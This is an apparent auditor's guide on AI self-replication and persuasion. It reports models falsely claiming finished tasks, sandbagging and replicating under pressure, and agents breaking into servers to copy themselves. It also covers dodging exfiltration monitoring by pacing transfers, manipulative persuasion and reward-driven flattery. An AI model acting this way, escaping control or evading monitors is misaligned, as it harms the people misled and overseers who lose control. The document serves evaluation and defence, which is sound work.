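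Some of the failures may not reflect a lack of ability. The institute saw models report that they had finished a task when they had done nothing, stop early despite instructions not to, or skip a step that looked ethically dubious. Others noticed that the environment was simulated and then refused to continue. A tester who saw only the scores would have mistaken all of these for inability, as they would with a model that was sandbagging (deliberately underperforming).

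According to the institute, a model that can't do every component task probably can't replicate, and a developer could use that as evidence in a safety case. Success on every task would not prove that the model could combine them. But the inference from failure assumes that the model has no way around the task it failed. In 2025 the identity check was among the main obstacles, yet an agent could avoid it by breaking into somebody else's computer or working with a human accomplice. Auditors should therefore check whether the model could have avoided each task it failed.

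The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, tracks results on 11 of the 20 evaluations over time. The best model in early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models had passed 60%. These tests used simplified versions of the real tasks in controlled settings. The institute considered the models unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions, where they would have to complete several steps in a row without anyone noticing. The top models were good at the early stages, obtaining money and computers, but worse at installing themselves on those computers and staying there.

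The institute had no evidence of a model trying to replicate spontaneously. Other researchers have reported attempts, but in situations that encouraged replication. Pan and colleagues told an agent to keep a system running during an upgrade, and it copied itself to another server. The upgrade notice it read gave the risk of self-replication as the reason for shutting down the old version, which may well have suggested the idea. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) describes a test in which agents manage services on a realistic cluster of servers, with goals such as balancing the load. According to Air and colleagues' summary, over half of the models tested attempted to replicate under operational pressure. But a human administrator would also start extra copies of an overloaded service, so it is hard to tell from the act alone whether anything has gone wrong.

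### From single stages to the whole chain

A model that succeeds at each stage of self-replication 60% of the time can still have a small chance of completing the whole process. Suppose there are five stages: obtaining weights, obtaining money, obtaining computers, installing the copy and keeping it running. If the stages are independent, the chance of completing all five in one attempt is 0.6⁵, or about 8%. Over ten independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is about 55%.

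An average can hide weak stages. A model that succeeds 90% of the time at three stages and 15% of the time at the other two also averages 60%, but its chance of completing the chain is only about 1.6% per attempt, or about 15% for at least one success in ten attempts. The AI Security Institute found that models were much better at some stages than others, so if the stages are independent, the 8% figure is probably too high for a model that averages 60%.

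The stages may not be independent. Suppose the agent works out how the network is arranged in 60% of attempts and then succeeds at every stage, but in the rest it never understands the network and fails at every stage. Each stage has a 60% success rate, and so does the whole chain. Success at one stage can also make failure at a later one more likely. An agent might take the weights quickly but set off an alarm that makes the later stages impossible, or save money by renting a computer too small to run the model. In the worst case, no attempt succeeds at every stage. Stage scores of 60% are therefore compatible with any result for the whole chain from 0% to 60%.

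Repeated attempts may not be independent either. If the model fails because it lacks one piece of knowledge, it will probably fail all ten times, and the chance of at least one success will be well below 55%. The chance will also be lower if the first failure alerts a defender who then fixes the security weakness. It may be higher if the agent keeps notes and learns from each failure.

There is some evidence on how well component tests predict results in longer tasks, though it isn't specific to replication. In *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) scored 13 models on misaligned motives, harmful capabilities and the ability to evade monitoring. They multiplied the three scores because they reasoned that a model needs all three to escape control. They then ran the models through 400 simulated cases and counted how often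 each completed a harmful objective without a monitor noticing. The combined score had a correlation of 0.84 with a model's average rate across all the cases, but only 0.57 with its rate in particular scenarios, which accounts for about a third of the variation. Component tests may therefore be decent for comparing models but poor at predicting whether a model would succeed in a given situation.

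### Testing the chain from end to end

In May 2026 Palisade Research published a test that combined several stages. Air and colleagues gave an agent a single instruction to break into a vulnerable server and set up a working copy of a model there. They counted an attempt as successful only if the copy answered requests.

Closed models improved very quickly on this test. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 6% of attempts, Opus 4.5 in 16% and Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, in 81%. GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 never succeeded, but GPT-5.4, from March 2026, succeeded in 33%. The open-weight model Qwen3.6-27B also reached 33%. These rates exclude runs in which a model refused, which makes them a better guide to what the models can do. GPT-5.4 refused in more than half of its runs, so it succeeded in only about 15% of all the runs in which it was asked to replicate.

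When the evaluators tested the stages together, Qwen3.5-122B gained full control of the target in 64% of the runs in which it didn't refuse. It then had to hand the copying over to a second agent, which found the model's files in only about 40% of those runs. The final success rate was 19%. If the evaluators had tested the copying stage separately, from a clean starting state, they would probably have overestimated how often the whole chain succeeds.

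In a further experiment, the agent had to copy itself from machine to machine. Given a single instruction, Qwen3.6-27B made three successive copies on servers in the United States, Finland and India, with each copy breaking into the next server. This took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and no human intervened.

The test still leaves out important parts of the problem. The closed models copied the weights of Qwen3.5-122B because they had no access to their own. Each target had one fairly easy weakness and no other defences. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security specialist quoted in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, compared such environments to "soft jelly" and thought the outcome might look much less alarming in a company with even a medium level of monitoring. Experts interviewed for Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* were more worried about criminals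 using such agents than about agents acting on their own.

The test also provides little evidence about whether a copy could survive for long. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026), agents on an isolated network twice set up their copies to restart automatically without being asked, but the researchers did not test long-term survival. Three months before Palisade's study, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* had described the gap between such laboratory demonstrations and robust persistence as large. As an example of a step that models could not reliably complete, it gave the identity checks required to rent cloud computers. Palisade's agents did not face these checks because they took over computers instead of renting them.

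While success rates have gone up, developers have reduced the role of self-replication in their safety rules. Anthropic's policy originally required stronger safeguards for a model that could replicate autonomously. According to Air and colleagues, the company downgraded the ability to a "checkpoint" in 2024 and removed it from the thresholds for stronger safeguards in 2026. OpenAI moved self-replication from the abilities it tracks to those it only researches, so the ability no longer affects whether the company may release a model. An auditor who checked only whether each company was following its own policy could now leave out self-replication.

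### What an auditor can check on site

A remote tester with a good scaffold, some isolated machines and a version of the model that doesn't refuse can test most of the later stages, but can't reproduce the company's own defences around the weights. The AI Security Institute had to build imitation defences for RepliBench. It lists full tests in realistic security environments as future work, and says they are hard to build because real systems are so complex. An auditor inside the company can test the real system. With the company's agreement, the auditor could put decoy weights behind the controls that protect the genuine ones, give an agent the same permissions as the company's internal agents, and see how far it gets.

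An auditor on site can also look for signs that an agent has already tried to replicate itself. A company could send the relevant records to a remote tester, but the tester would have trouble finding out whether any were missing. Someone on site can compare the records with the machines they describe and question the staff who run those machines.

Records of access to the weights are a good place to start. A storage system can log which account opened the files, from which machine and when. Most entries will be routine, because every server that runs the model has to load its weights. The auditor compares the log with the list of jobs that staff approved and asks for an explanation of any access that doesn't match an approved job. AI agents' accounts deserve the closest attention, since an agent may still have permissions from an earlier task.

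The auditor next examines outgoing network traffic. Model weights are hard to smuggle out because the files are large. Even at one byte per parameter, a model with 122 billion parameters takes up 122 gigabytes. A transfer of that size to an unfamiliar address should stand out if someone is monitoring the traffic. But an agent that spread the transfer over 30 days would send only about 4 gigabytes a day, so the auditor needs totals over weeks as well as alerts for sudden peaks.

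A copy running on the company's own machines would never appear in the outgoing traffic, but unexplained use of computing power could reveal it. Suppose a company has 10,000 AI chips, which provide 1.68 million chip-hours a week. If the records explain 99.9% of those hours, the remaining 1,680 equal ten chips running all week. Air and colleagues ran their 122-billion-parameter model on two chips, so ten could run five copies. A larger model would need more chips and be harder to hide, but the example shows how exact the records have to be.

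None of these checks is certain to catch a capable agent. Early attempts by an AI system to gain resources may leave obvious traces, according to *Signals in the Noise* (2026), but a more capable agent might learn to leave fewer, pace itself and disguise its activity as legitimate work. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) adds that when an agent keeps moving between short-lived environments, as reportedly happened in the Hugging Face attack, any one machine may show only part of what it did. Nobody has yet established how reliably any monitoring system can detect such movement. An on-site auditor can at least measure how well the company's monitoring detects simpler attempts. To do this, the auditor has the security team send decoy files the size of the model out of the network by several routes and at different speeds, then counts how many the monitoring system flags.

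## How is a model's power to persuade measured?

Persuasion is harder to observe than self-replication, which a tester can detect by looking for a running copy of the model. Persuasion happens in a person's mind, and that person may not notice it. Measuring it well takes an experiment with human participants, often thousands of them, although evaluators also use cheaper tests that involve only models.

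### The standard experiment

Researchers recruit adults through an online panel and ask them to rate, from 0 to 100, how much they agree with a statement such as "The police should use live facial recognition in public." Software then randomly assigns each person to one of two groups. People in the treatment group chat with a model instructed to persuade them, while the control group does something else. Everyone then rates the statement again. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' average second ratings.

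People may change their rating because they have had time to think or have guessed what the researchers hope to find, so comparing each person's first and second ratings isn't enough. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so these changes should largely cancel out when the groups are compared.

The difference is an estimate, and its 95% interval shows how far chance could have shifted it. With *n* people in each group and a standard deviation of *σ* (a measure of how widely the ratings vary), the interval extends about 1.96 × *σ* × √(2/*n*) points to either side. If each group has 1,000 people, *σ* is 30 and the effect is 8 points, the interval runs from 5.4 to 10.6. Much of the variation comes from opinions people held beforehand, so analysts adjust for the first ratings. If that cuts *σ* to 20, the interval narrows to between 6.2 and 9.8. For an 80% chance of detecting a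 1-point difference between two similar models, a tester would need about 6,300 people in each group, even with *σ* at 20.

A persuasion experiment measures different things depending on what its control group does, so the same model can seem highly persuasive in one experiment and ordinary in another. If the control group sees no message, or chats with a model about something neutral, the experiment measures the full effect of the persuasive conversation. If the control group reads a static text or talks to a human persuader, the experiment measures how much more persuasive the model is than the text or the human.

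Participants who drop out can also distort the result. If those who found the model irritating leave before the second rating, the model will look more persuasive than it was. Researchers check whether more people left one group than another and recalculate the effect under pessimistic assumptions about those who left. Some also contact participants again weeks or months later to see how much of the effect remains.

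### What makes a model more persuasive?

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025, later published in *Science*) reports three such experiments, which tested 19 models on 707 political issues with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. Conversation was clearly more persuasive than a static message. GPT-4o moved people's views 2.9 points further in conversation than with a 200-word message, a 41% larger effect.

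Larger models were slightly more persuasive, gaining about 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in the computing power used in training. Post-training, the fine-tuning that follows, could matter more. Two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points. The researchers also trained a separate model on 56,283 conversations to predict which reply would change a person's mind the most, and used it to choose among at least 12 candidate replies at each turn. This raised the effect of a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, from about 6 points to 9, about the same as the older version of GPT-4o. An auditor therefore can't assume that a small model is unpersuasive.

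A model's instructions also affected how persuasive it was. Models told to supply facts and evidence shifted people's opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Telling stories or appealing to people's moral values worked less well. Models tended to persuade more when they made more checkable claims, by about 0.3 points per claim.

Many of those claims were false. An automated fact-checker, whose ratings agreed well with those of professionals, rated 81% of claims across all the conversations as accurate. But for the newer GPT-4o, the figure fell from 78% to 62% when it was told to use information. The researchers estimated that a model set up for maximum persuasion would move people 15.9 points, with nearly 30% of its claims inaccurate. The false claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one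 model to make up information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Inaccuracy seems to be more a by-product of making so many claims.

### Models against expert humans

An effect of 10 points is hard to interpret without knowing what a skilled person could achieve. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared models including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 with five groups of human persuaders. The debaters among them had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, and the best persuaders could win £1,000.

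| Human persuaders | Preparation | Effect over control, in points (95% interval) | Models' lead, in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary panel members | None | 4.7 (3.3 to 6.1) | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 3 hours of practice | 7.2 (5.8 to 8.7) | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | Issues 7 days ahead | 6.9 (5.4 to 8.5) | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 (6.8 to 9.7) | 4.6 |
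| The same debaters after coaching | About 8 more hours, with the model that beat them | 9.7 (7.7 to 11.8) | 4.1 |

No human's estimated effect was higher than the models' average. The models' lead seems to have come mostly from speed. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited a model to roughly the debaters' length and pace, it did no better than the coached debaters (a difference of 0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6). The humans also couldn't paste in prepared text. The lead might shrink in a spoken conversation, because long replies take time to say aloud.

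In the final experiment, each of 2,888 people had a conversation and could then give any part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. People who talked to Claude Opus 4.6 gave 21.3 pence more than the control group, and people who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more. The difference of 14.7 pence has an interval from 11.3 to 18.1, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

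### Personal data, and how long effects last

Many people worry that a model could use what it knows about someone to find the argument that works on them. *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) reports an early test in which 820 people debated either GPT-4 or another person. When GPT-4 had personal data about its opponent, the odds that the opponent would agree with it more afterwards were 82% higher than in debates between humans. Without the data, the odds were 21% higher, a difference that could easily have been chance.

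The much larger 2025 study found that personalisation added only 0.43 points. By the calculation above, a simple two-group experiment would need about 34,000 people in each group to detect an effect that small. An experiment with 820 people can detect only a large effect, and its estimate is imprecise (the interval around the 82% runs from 26% to 161%). The larger study is better evidence about the kinds of personalisation it tested, which used people's demographic details, politics and stated reasons for an opinion. It doesn't rule out a stronger effect from a chatbot that has talked to someone every day for a year. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, argues that researchers should ask which forms of personalisation work, and how well, instead of whether personalisation works at all.

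The same survey recounts an experiment in which GPT-4 argued against conspiracy theories that participants believed. Their belief fell by about 21%, and the effect persisted when Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked again ten days and two months later. Changes in political opinion have proved less durable. In the 2025 study, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants in the comparison with expert humans again in September 2026, typically ten months after the conversation. The models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after four and a half months. Nobody knows yet whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect.

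### Separating manipulation from persuasion

A shift of 8 points could mean that a person weighed good evidence and changed their mind, or that the model frightened them with an invented danger. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., Google DeepMind, 2026) therefore measures the model's methods separately from their results. The paper treats influence as manipulative when it bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts.

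The team tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India, in conversations about public policy, investments and health supplements. One version of the model had a hidden goal and was told to use manipulative tactics. A second version had the same goal but was told not to deceive. The control group turned over cards with one-sided arguments. Another model then checked the policy conversations for eight manipulative cues, including appeals to guilt, false urgency and attempts to make people doubt their own perception.

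The team reported changes in belief as odds ratios, which are easy to misread. In the policy experiment, 232 of the 508 people who began on the other side switched after talking to the model with no instructions to manipulate, compared with 174 of 553 who saw the cards. The odds of switching were 232 to 276 in the first group and 174 to 379 in the second, which gives an odds ratio of 1.83. The share who switched was 46% in the first group and 31% in the second, so people in the first group were not 83% more likely to switch, as the odds ratio might suggest.

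An odds ratio also depends on how persuasive the control is. The model told to manipulate had a ratio of 3.44 for switching investments but only 1.42 for switching supplements. The supplement ratio was low because 46% of people switched with the cards alone, compared with 55% of those who talked to this model. It therefore doesn't show that people are hard to manipulate about their health. An auditor should ask for the raw counts as well as the ratio.

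The model used at least one manipulative cue in 30.3% of its replies when told to manipulate and in 8.8% when not told to. Even so, the results often did not differ significantly between the two conditions. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change of belief, while casting doubt on other sources of information was associated with more. These correlations are exploratory, but they are a reason for auditors not to treat a count of cues as a measure of harm.

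A count of cues can also miss manipulation. None of the eight cues covers a false statistic delivered calmly, so a tester also needs to check the facts. Asking participants whether the model misled them isn't enough, because in the comparison with expert humans, the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether participants thought the persuader had made things up.

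### Cheaper tests

The experiments with expert humans ran from October 2025 to May 2026, and a developer can release several models in that time. Testers can save time by having a second model play the person being persuaded. This costs little and harms nobody, so they can give the persuader more aggressive instructions than they could use on people. Akbulut and colleagues tried this alongside their human experiments. With simulated users, manipulative cues appeared in 64.5% of replies when the model was instructed to manipulate and in 22.3% when it wasn't. Both rates were more than double those with real people, though the instruction also raised the rate with real people. Simulated users may therefore show which set-up produces more manipulation, but not how often it would happen in practice.

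Models' judgments are a poor guide to whether a human would change their mind. Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, compared models' judgments with those of people in online discussions who had said whether a reply changed their view. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the models scored between 0.08 and 0.18. If half the replies had changed someone's view and the models had also said yes half the time, they would have been right in 54% to 59% of cases. Simulated participants can also produce false positives. According to *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026), they can produce significant results for up to 83% of effects that were not significant in humans, depending on the model.

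A model can also judge which of two arguments is more persuasive. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), a model judge agreed with the majority of human raters 72% of the time, while pairs of raters agreed with each other 56% of the time. However, the raters chose the argument they found more persuasive, and people can admire an argument without changing their minds. Model judges seem more reliable at describing a text, for instance by counting its factual claims, than at predicting its effect on a reader.

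Another inexpensive test checks whether a model will try to persuade someone of something harmful. In *It's the Thought that Counts* (2025), a judge model reads the conversation and scores the latest message 1 if it contains any attempt at persuasion and 0 if not, whether or not the attempt would work. This measures the model's willingness, and so its safeguards, on subjects that would be unsafe to try on people. It can't predict how many people the model would convince, since a model may be good or bad at persuasion whether it always tries or always refuses.

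### Would people listen if nobody paid them?

People who join a paid panel and agree to discuss politics with a stranger are unlike the general public, many of whom would leave the conversation. They may also give the answers they think the researchers want. Evidence on behaviour addresses the second problem fairly well. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues had models encourage people to sign one of eight real petitions. A signature counted only if the person went to a separate website and entered their name and email address. In two experiments with 14,779 British adults, the conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points.

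A model can also influence what people buy. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 regular readers chose an ebook to keep. When a chatbot was free to promote sponsored titles, 61.2% of people chose one, far more than when those titles were only displayed prominently. Only 17.9% detected the chatbot's bias.

The objection that participants are a captive audience is harder to answer. In the 2025 study they could leave after two exchanges and still collect their fee, yet they stayed for seven on average, so the conversations evidently held their interest. However, they had already chosen to take part, and the actions required little of them, just a signature or part of a £1 bonus they had only just received. These experiments are good evidence that a model can influence people who listen to it, but they can't show how many people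 would listen, which depends on a persuader's reach.

In the petition study, the models and prompts that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures, which gives auditors another reason to measure behaviour directly. Supplying facts was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst of eight strategies for getting signatures. It raised the signing rate by 16.2 percentage points, compared with 23.7 for a mixture of all the techniques. Hackenburg and colleagues found that opinions moved mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did.

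They also report no correlation between a condition's effect on opinions and its effect on signatures (0.05 in the first experiment). That figure comes from only 15 conditions, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5. The two effects may still be related, but an auditor who has measured only opinions doesn't know what actions the model can persuade people to take.

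### What consent rules out

Researchers have a duty to protect people who agree to take part in these experiments from harm. The DeepMind team considered it indefensible to cause real harm, so it invented the supplements, investment funds and charities, and told participants afterwards that they were fictional. Researchers therefore cannot use experiments of this kind to test directly whether a model could persuade someone to give up their savings.

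Debriefing also limits what researchers can learn about lasting harm. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, Costello and colleagues (2026) warned people beforehand that the information might be inaccurate. Everyone a model had tried to convince of a conspiracy theory received a correction before leaving. This was the right thing to do, but nobody can now measure how long the false belief would have lasted without the correction.

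An experiment resembles covert persuasion less when participants know more about it. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), an experiment in the United Kingdom, found that a chatbot persuades people less when they know it is meant to persuade them. Researchers therefore often withhold information. In the comparison with expert humans, participants did not know whether their partner was a person or a machine. Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, revealed the persuader's identity at the end, along with the correct answers to the quiz questions they had argued about. Waiting until the end seems a reasonable compromise, because participants have agreed to be in a study and learn the truth before they leave.

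Researchers at the University of Zurich had AI agents post comments in r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions. They did not tell the forum's members. The moderators denounced this as an unauthorised experiment on 26 April 2025. The study's leader received a warning, and the ethics committee moved to a stricter review process. The researchers, whose names are not public, circulated an extended abstract, and *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) examined the tactics their agents had used.

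The covert experiment was scientifically attractive because its participants were not paid to listen and behaved as they normally would. But they had no chance to refuse or withdraw. The experiment would not have fully answered the objection about paid volunteers either, because people who ask strangers to change their minds are not typical of the public. An auditor who wants to know how a model influences people outside an experiment needs other evidence, such as records of how people already use it.

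Concern for participants also makes published results harder to check. The AI Security Institute, which funded the comparison with expert humans, does not share the full set of transcripts with outsiders because they often contain personal data. A record of which conversations changed people's minds could also help someone train a more persuasive model.

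## How could an auditor detect persuasion on a large scale?

A model that wins most of its arguments has little influence if few people talk to it. To estimate what it could do to a whole population, an auditor also needs to know how many people somebody could approach, how many of them would engage, and how much of the change would last. Multiplying these gives a rough estimate:

people changed = people approached × share who engage × share changed per conversation × share of the change that lasts

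Suppose a campaign approaches 1,000,000 people, 5% of them talk to its chatbot, and each conversation has a 3% chance of changing someone's mind. The campaign initially changes 1,500 minds. If 40% of the change lasts a month, roughly what the 2025 study of GPT-4o found, 600 people remain changed. The 3% is a net figure, after subtracting people the chatbot moves in the opposite direction. It also differs from an average shift of 3 points on a 100-point scale, which can happen without anybody changing sides.

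The 5% engagement rate may be too high for a campaign aimed at strangers. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) ran advertisements on Meta's platforms that offered people $1 to talk to a chatbot. The advertisements reached 8,253 people and produced 73 conversations in which the user wrote at least two messages (about 0.9%). The table shows how the estimate for 1,000,000 people varies with the engagement rate and the share of people changed. All of these inputs except the 0.9% are assumptions.

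| Scenario | Share who engage | Share changed | Changed at first | Still changed after a month |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting assumptions | 5% | 3% | 1,500 | 600 |
| A model twice as persuasive | 5% | 6% | 3,000 | 1,200 |
| Strangers who see an advertisement | 0.9% | 3% | 270 | 108 |
| People who already use the chatbot | 50% | 3% | 15,000 | 6,000 |

Doubling any factor doubles the result, so the estimate depends mostly on reach, which varies the most. A better model might double or triple the effect of a conversation, but engagement differs more than fiftyfold between the last two rows, and the number of people approached can vary even more.

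The companies that run popular chatbots already have a large audience. Chen and colleagues cite an estimate of 121 million daily users for six leading chatbots in March 2025. Suppose one chatbot had 100 million daily users and 0.5% of them discussed an election with it, which is close to the share of American conversations that were about elections or voting in Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026). If slanted answers changed the minds of 3% of those users, the chatbot would persuade 15,000 people in a day without any advertising. An auditor should do separate calculations for outsiders who have to find an audience and for a model that already has one.

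### What it costs to change a mind

Chen and colleagues estimate that a chatbot costs $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for campaign advertisements. In their experiments, a conversation and a video had about the same effect. Both raised support for letting undocumented immigrants pay the lower tuition charged to state residents by about 13 percentage points, and about 5 points of that increase remained about five weeks later. Most of the difference in cost therefore comes from the researchers' assumptions about conditions outside the experiments.

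For the chatbot, they divided the cost of a conversation by the lasting effect of 0.05. A Meta advertisement that offered no payment for taking part brought in conversations at $3.68 each, so the result was about $74. Running the model accounted for about 5 cents of the $3.68, and almost all the rest paid for getting someone's attention.

For the video, they assumed that each view cost 5 cents. They also assumed that an advertisement would have only 1% of its experimental effect in real life, because people in the experiment had to watch it and pay attention. That leaves an effect of 0.05 percentage points, which puts the cost at $100 ($0.05 ÷ 0.0005). The 1% was the lowest estimate from the 12 experts they consulted. The median estimate, 14%, would lower the cost to about $7.

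They applied no such discount to the chatbot. If it had only 14% of its experimental effect, it would cost roughly $340 to $530 per person. That discount may be too large, since someone who chooses to start a conversation is probably more attentive than someone waiting for an advertisement to end. But Chen and colleagues found that participants from their paid panel were more persuadable, or more willing to engage, than people recruited through Meta. The published figures don't establish that chatbots are the cheaper way to persuade people. The study also defined a "persuaded voter" as someone who had come to support a policy, and did not count votes.

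The models in that study are now old, but *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) compares newer ones with campaign advertisements and concludes that AI can be "a powerful alternative for persuasion". Doubling a chatbot's effect would halve the cost per person persuaded but would not increase the number of people who talk to it. The panel had about 110,000 active users in the United States, and even if all of them talked to the chatbot, it would persuade only about 5,500.

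### What influence operations have achieved

An influence operation is a campaign to change opinions while hiding who is behind it. Developers publish reports on the operations they find among their models' users, and these reports show what people attempt outside experiments. OpenAI rates the operations on the Breakout Scale, which has six categories. The scale measures how far a campaign spread, so a high rating doesn't show that the campaign changed anyone's mind.

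Many of these operations reached few people. OpenAI reported that the main X account of one operation, "Stop News", had 172 followers in August 2025, and none of its posts seemed to have more than four retweets, though its most viewed video had 63,300 views. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* described accounts that promoted a supposed institute of experts. Security Affairs' *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation* reported that most of the campaign's posts received few views, although its Telegram channels had around 10,000 to 20,000 followers each.

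Anthropic found about 70 websites that posed as independent local news outlets and traced them to an advertising agency based in France. Search Engine Journal's *Claude's New Rules Target Fake Sources Built To Sway AI Answers* reports that the sites had published at least 8,913 articles in around 20 languages, but that most of the articles received little engagement.

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, describes a Russian campaign in Latin America that relied on real institutions. It is the widest-reaching operation OpenAI has found and the first it has put in Category 5. The Russian operators said they had impersonated an education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist whose movement sided with the Nazis. A Polish news report about one event led a member of the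 European Parliament to suggest an entry ban for Bandera's supporters, according to KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). AI-made fakes were a minority of the work, and the operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports for their superiors.

In the Iranian campaign, the same operators spread their content in two ways. They invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles with about a dozen real outlets. They also posted comments on social media, which attracted little engagement. OpenAI put the articles in Category 4 and the comments in Category 2, according to Qazinform's *OpenAI disrupts Russian, Iranian AI-enabled influence operations*. The articles spread further because established outlets already had readers.

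These cases fit the calculation, but they include only operations that a developer detected and chose to disclose. The Russian operators were caught partly because they used ChatGPT for their paperwork, and more careful operators may have escaped notice. The Russian operators' own claims are also unreliable. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* reports that they asked the models to find incidents they could take credit for.

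### What an auditor could examine inside the company

An auditor can run the experiments from the previous section on a model without its safeguards. The threat reports suggest also testing it as an agent. The auditor could give the model a scaffold and access to imitation newsrooms and social networks, then ask it to invent an expert, write articles under the expert's name and get editors to accept them. The editors should be people who have agreed to take part, because simulated people are a poor guide to what would convince real ones.

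With fine-tuning access, the auditor can also train a copy of the model to persuade and measure how much more persuasive it becomes. The company may already have such a version, perhaps to sell products, so the auditor should ask to see every model the company has trained on sales, fundraising or campaign conversations.

Training can also make a model more manipulative without anyone intending it. If the training process rewards replies that users rate highly, the model may learn to flatter them or agree with their mistakes. If it rewards long conversations, the model may learn to keep people talking. An auditor inside the company can list everything that earned a reward and read the replies that scored best. Comparing checkpoints from before and after each stage of training can help locate the cause. If, for example, the model agrees with 10% of users' false statements before a stage that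 rewards approval and 25% afterwards, the auditor has good reason to suspect the reward and could confirm the suspicion by repeating the stage without that reward.

Auditors should examine product experiments just as closely. A company that tries two versions of a chatbot and keeps whichever one users return to more often is selecting for engagement, even if no training reward is based on engagement.

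The auditor can search usage records for persuasion that is already happening, but these records are full of private conversations. Anthropic has a tool that uses Claude to read a sample of the conversations and answer a fixed set of questions written by researchers. Outsiders can then study the answers instead of the conversations. In a pilot that began in February 2026, Anthropic opened the tool to METR and a laboratory at the University of Oxford.

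Anthropic used the same tool on 250,000 conversations from one week before the American midterm elections. Requests that broke its election rules appeared in about 0.002% of conversations. That would be only about five conversations, too few for an auditor to learn much about rare abuse. A random sample is also a poor way to find an organised campaign. If a service handles 100 million conversations a week and an influence operation accounts for 1,000 of them, a sample of 250,000 would contain two or three on average, and each might look like an ordinary request to polish an article.

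An auditor would do better to start from suspicious accounts and look at everything they did. The accounts in OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) asked for code to automate logins on several social media platforms and for help editing work reports. An auditor could also set up a mock campaign through ordinary accounts, without publishing anything, and measure how long the company takes to notice.

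Finding a slant in the model's own answers requires a different search, because the users have done nothing suspicious. *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* reports that people get information from Claude rather than recommendations, and Anthropic found requests for advice on whom or what to vote for in only about 0.01% of American conversations. But supplying facts was among the best ways to change opinions in the experiments. The auditor could check whether the facts in a model's answers consistently favour one side, and whether that changed when the company released a new version. The weeks before a vote are a good time to look. Anthropic's *Elections and AI in 2024* (2024) reports that the election-related share of Claude's use rose from under 0.5% to just over 1% before that year's American election.

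### What the company cannot see

A developer can see someone write a post with its model but usually can't see who reads it. Social platforms can see which accounts shared it, how many of those accounts seem to belong to real people, and where their owners log in from. In the Iranian case, a platform's transparency settings showed that accounts supposedly belonging to Western journalists were based in Iran.

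One developer's records may also cover only part of a campaign. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) warns that operators may use different AI models at different points in their work. If they run an open-weight model on their own computers, no developer has a record of that use. An auditor would need information from several companies to reconstruct the campaign.

Governments can investigate further than companies by intercepting communications or compelling banks to reveal who paid for a campaign. OpenAI, for example, thought the Iranian activity looked like the work of a commercial firm for hire but could not identify the firm. Even complete records from companies and governments would show only who saw a message. Finding out whether it changed their minds would take a survey with a control group.

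### How developers treat the risk

OpenAI's first safety framework, labelled "Beta", tracked four categories of risk: persuasion, cybersecurity, biological and other weapons, and model autonomy. OpenAI graded each from "low" to "critical". It rated its o1 model a medium risk for persuasion, but Chen and colleagues object that the rating relied mainly on how persuasive people judged a message to be, which is rarely a good guide to its effect.

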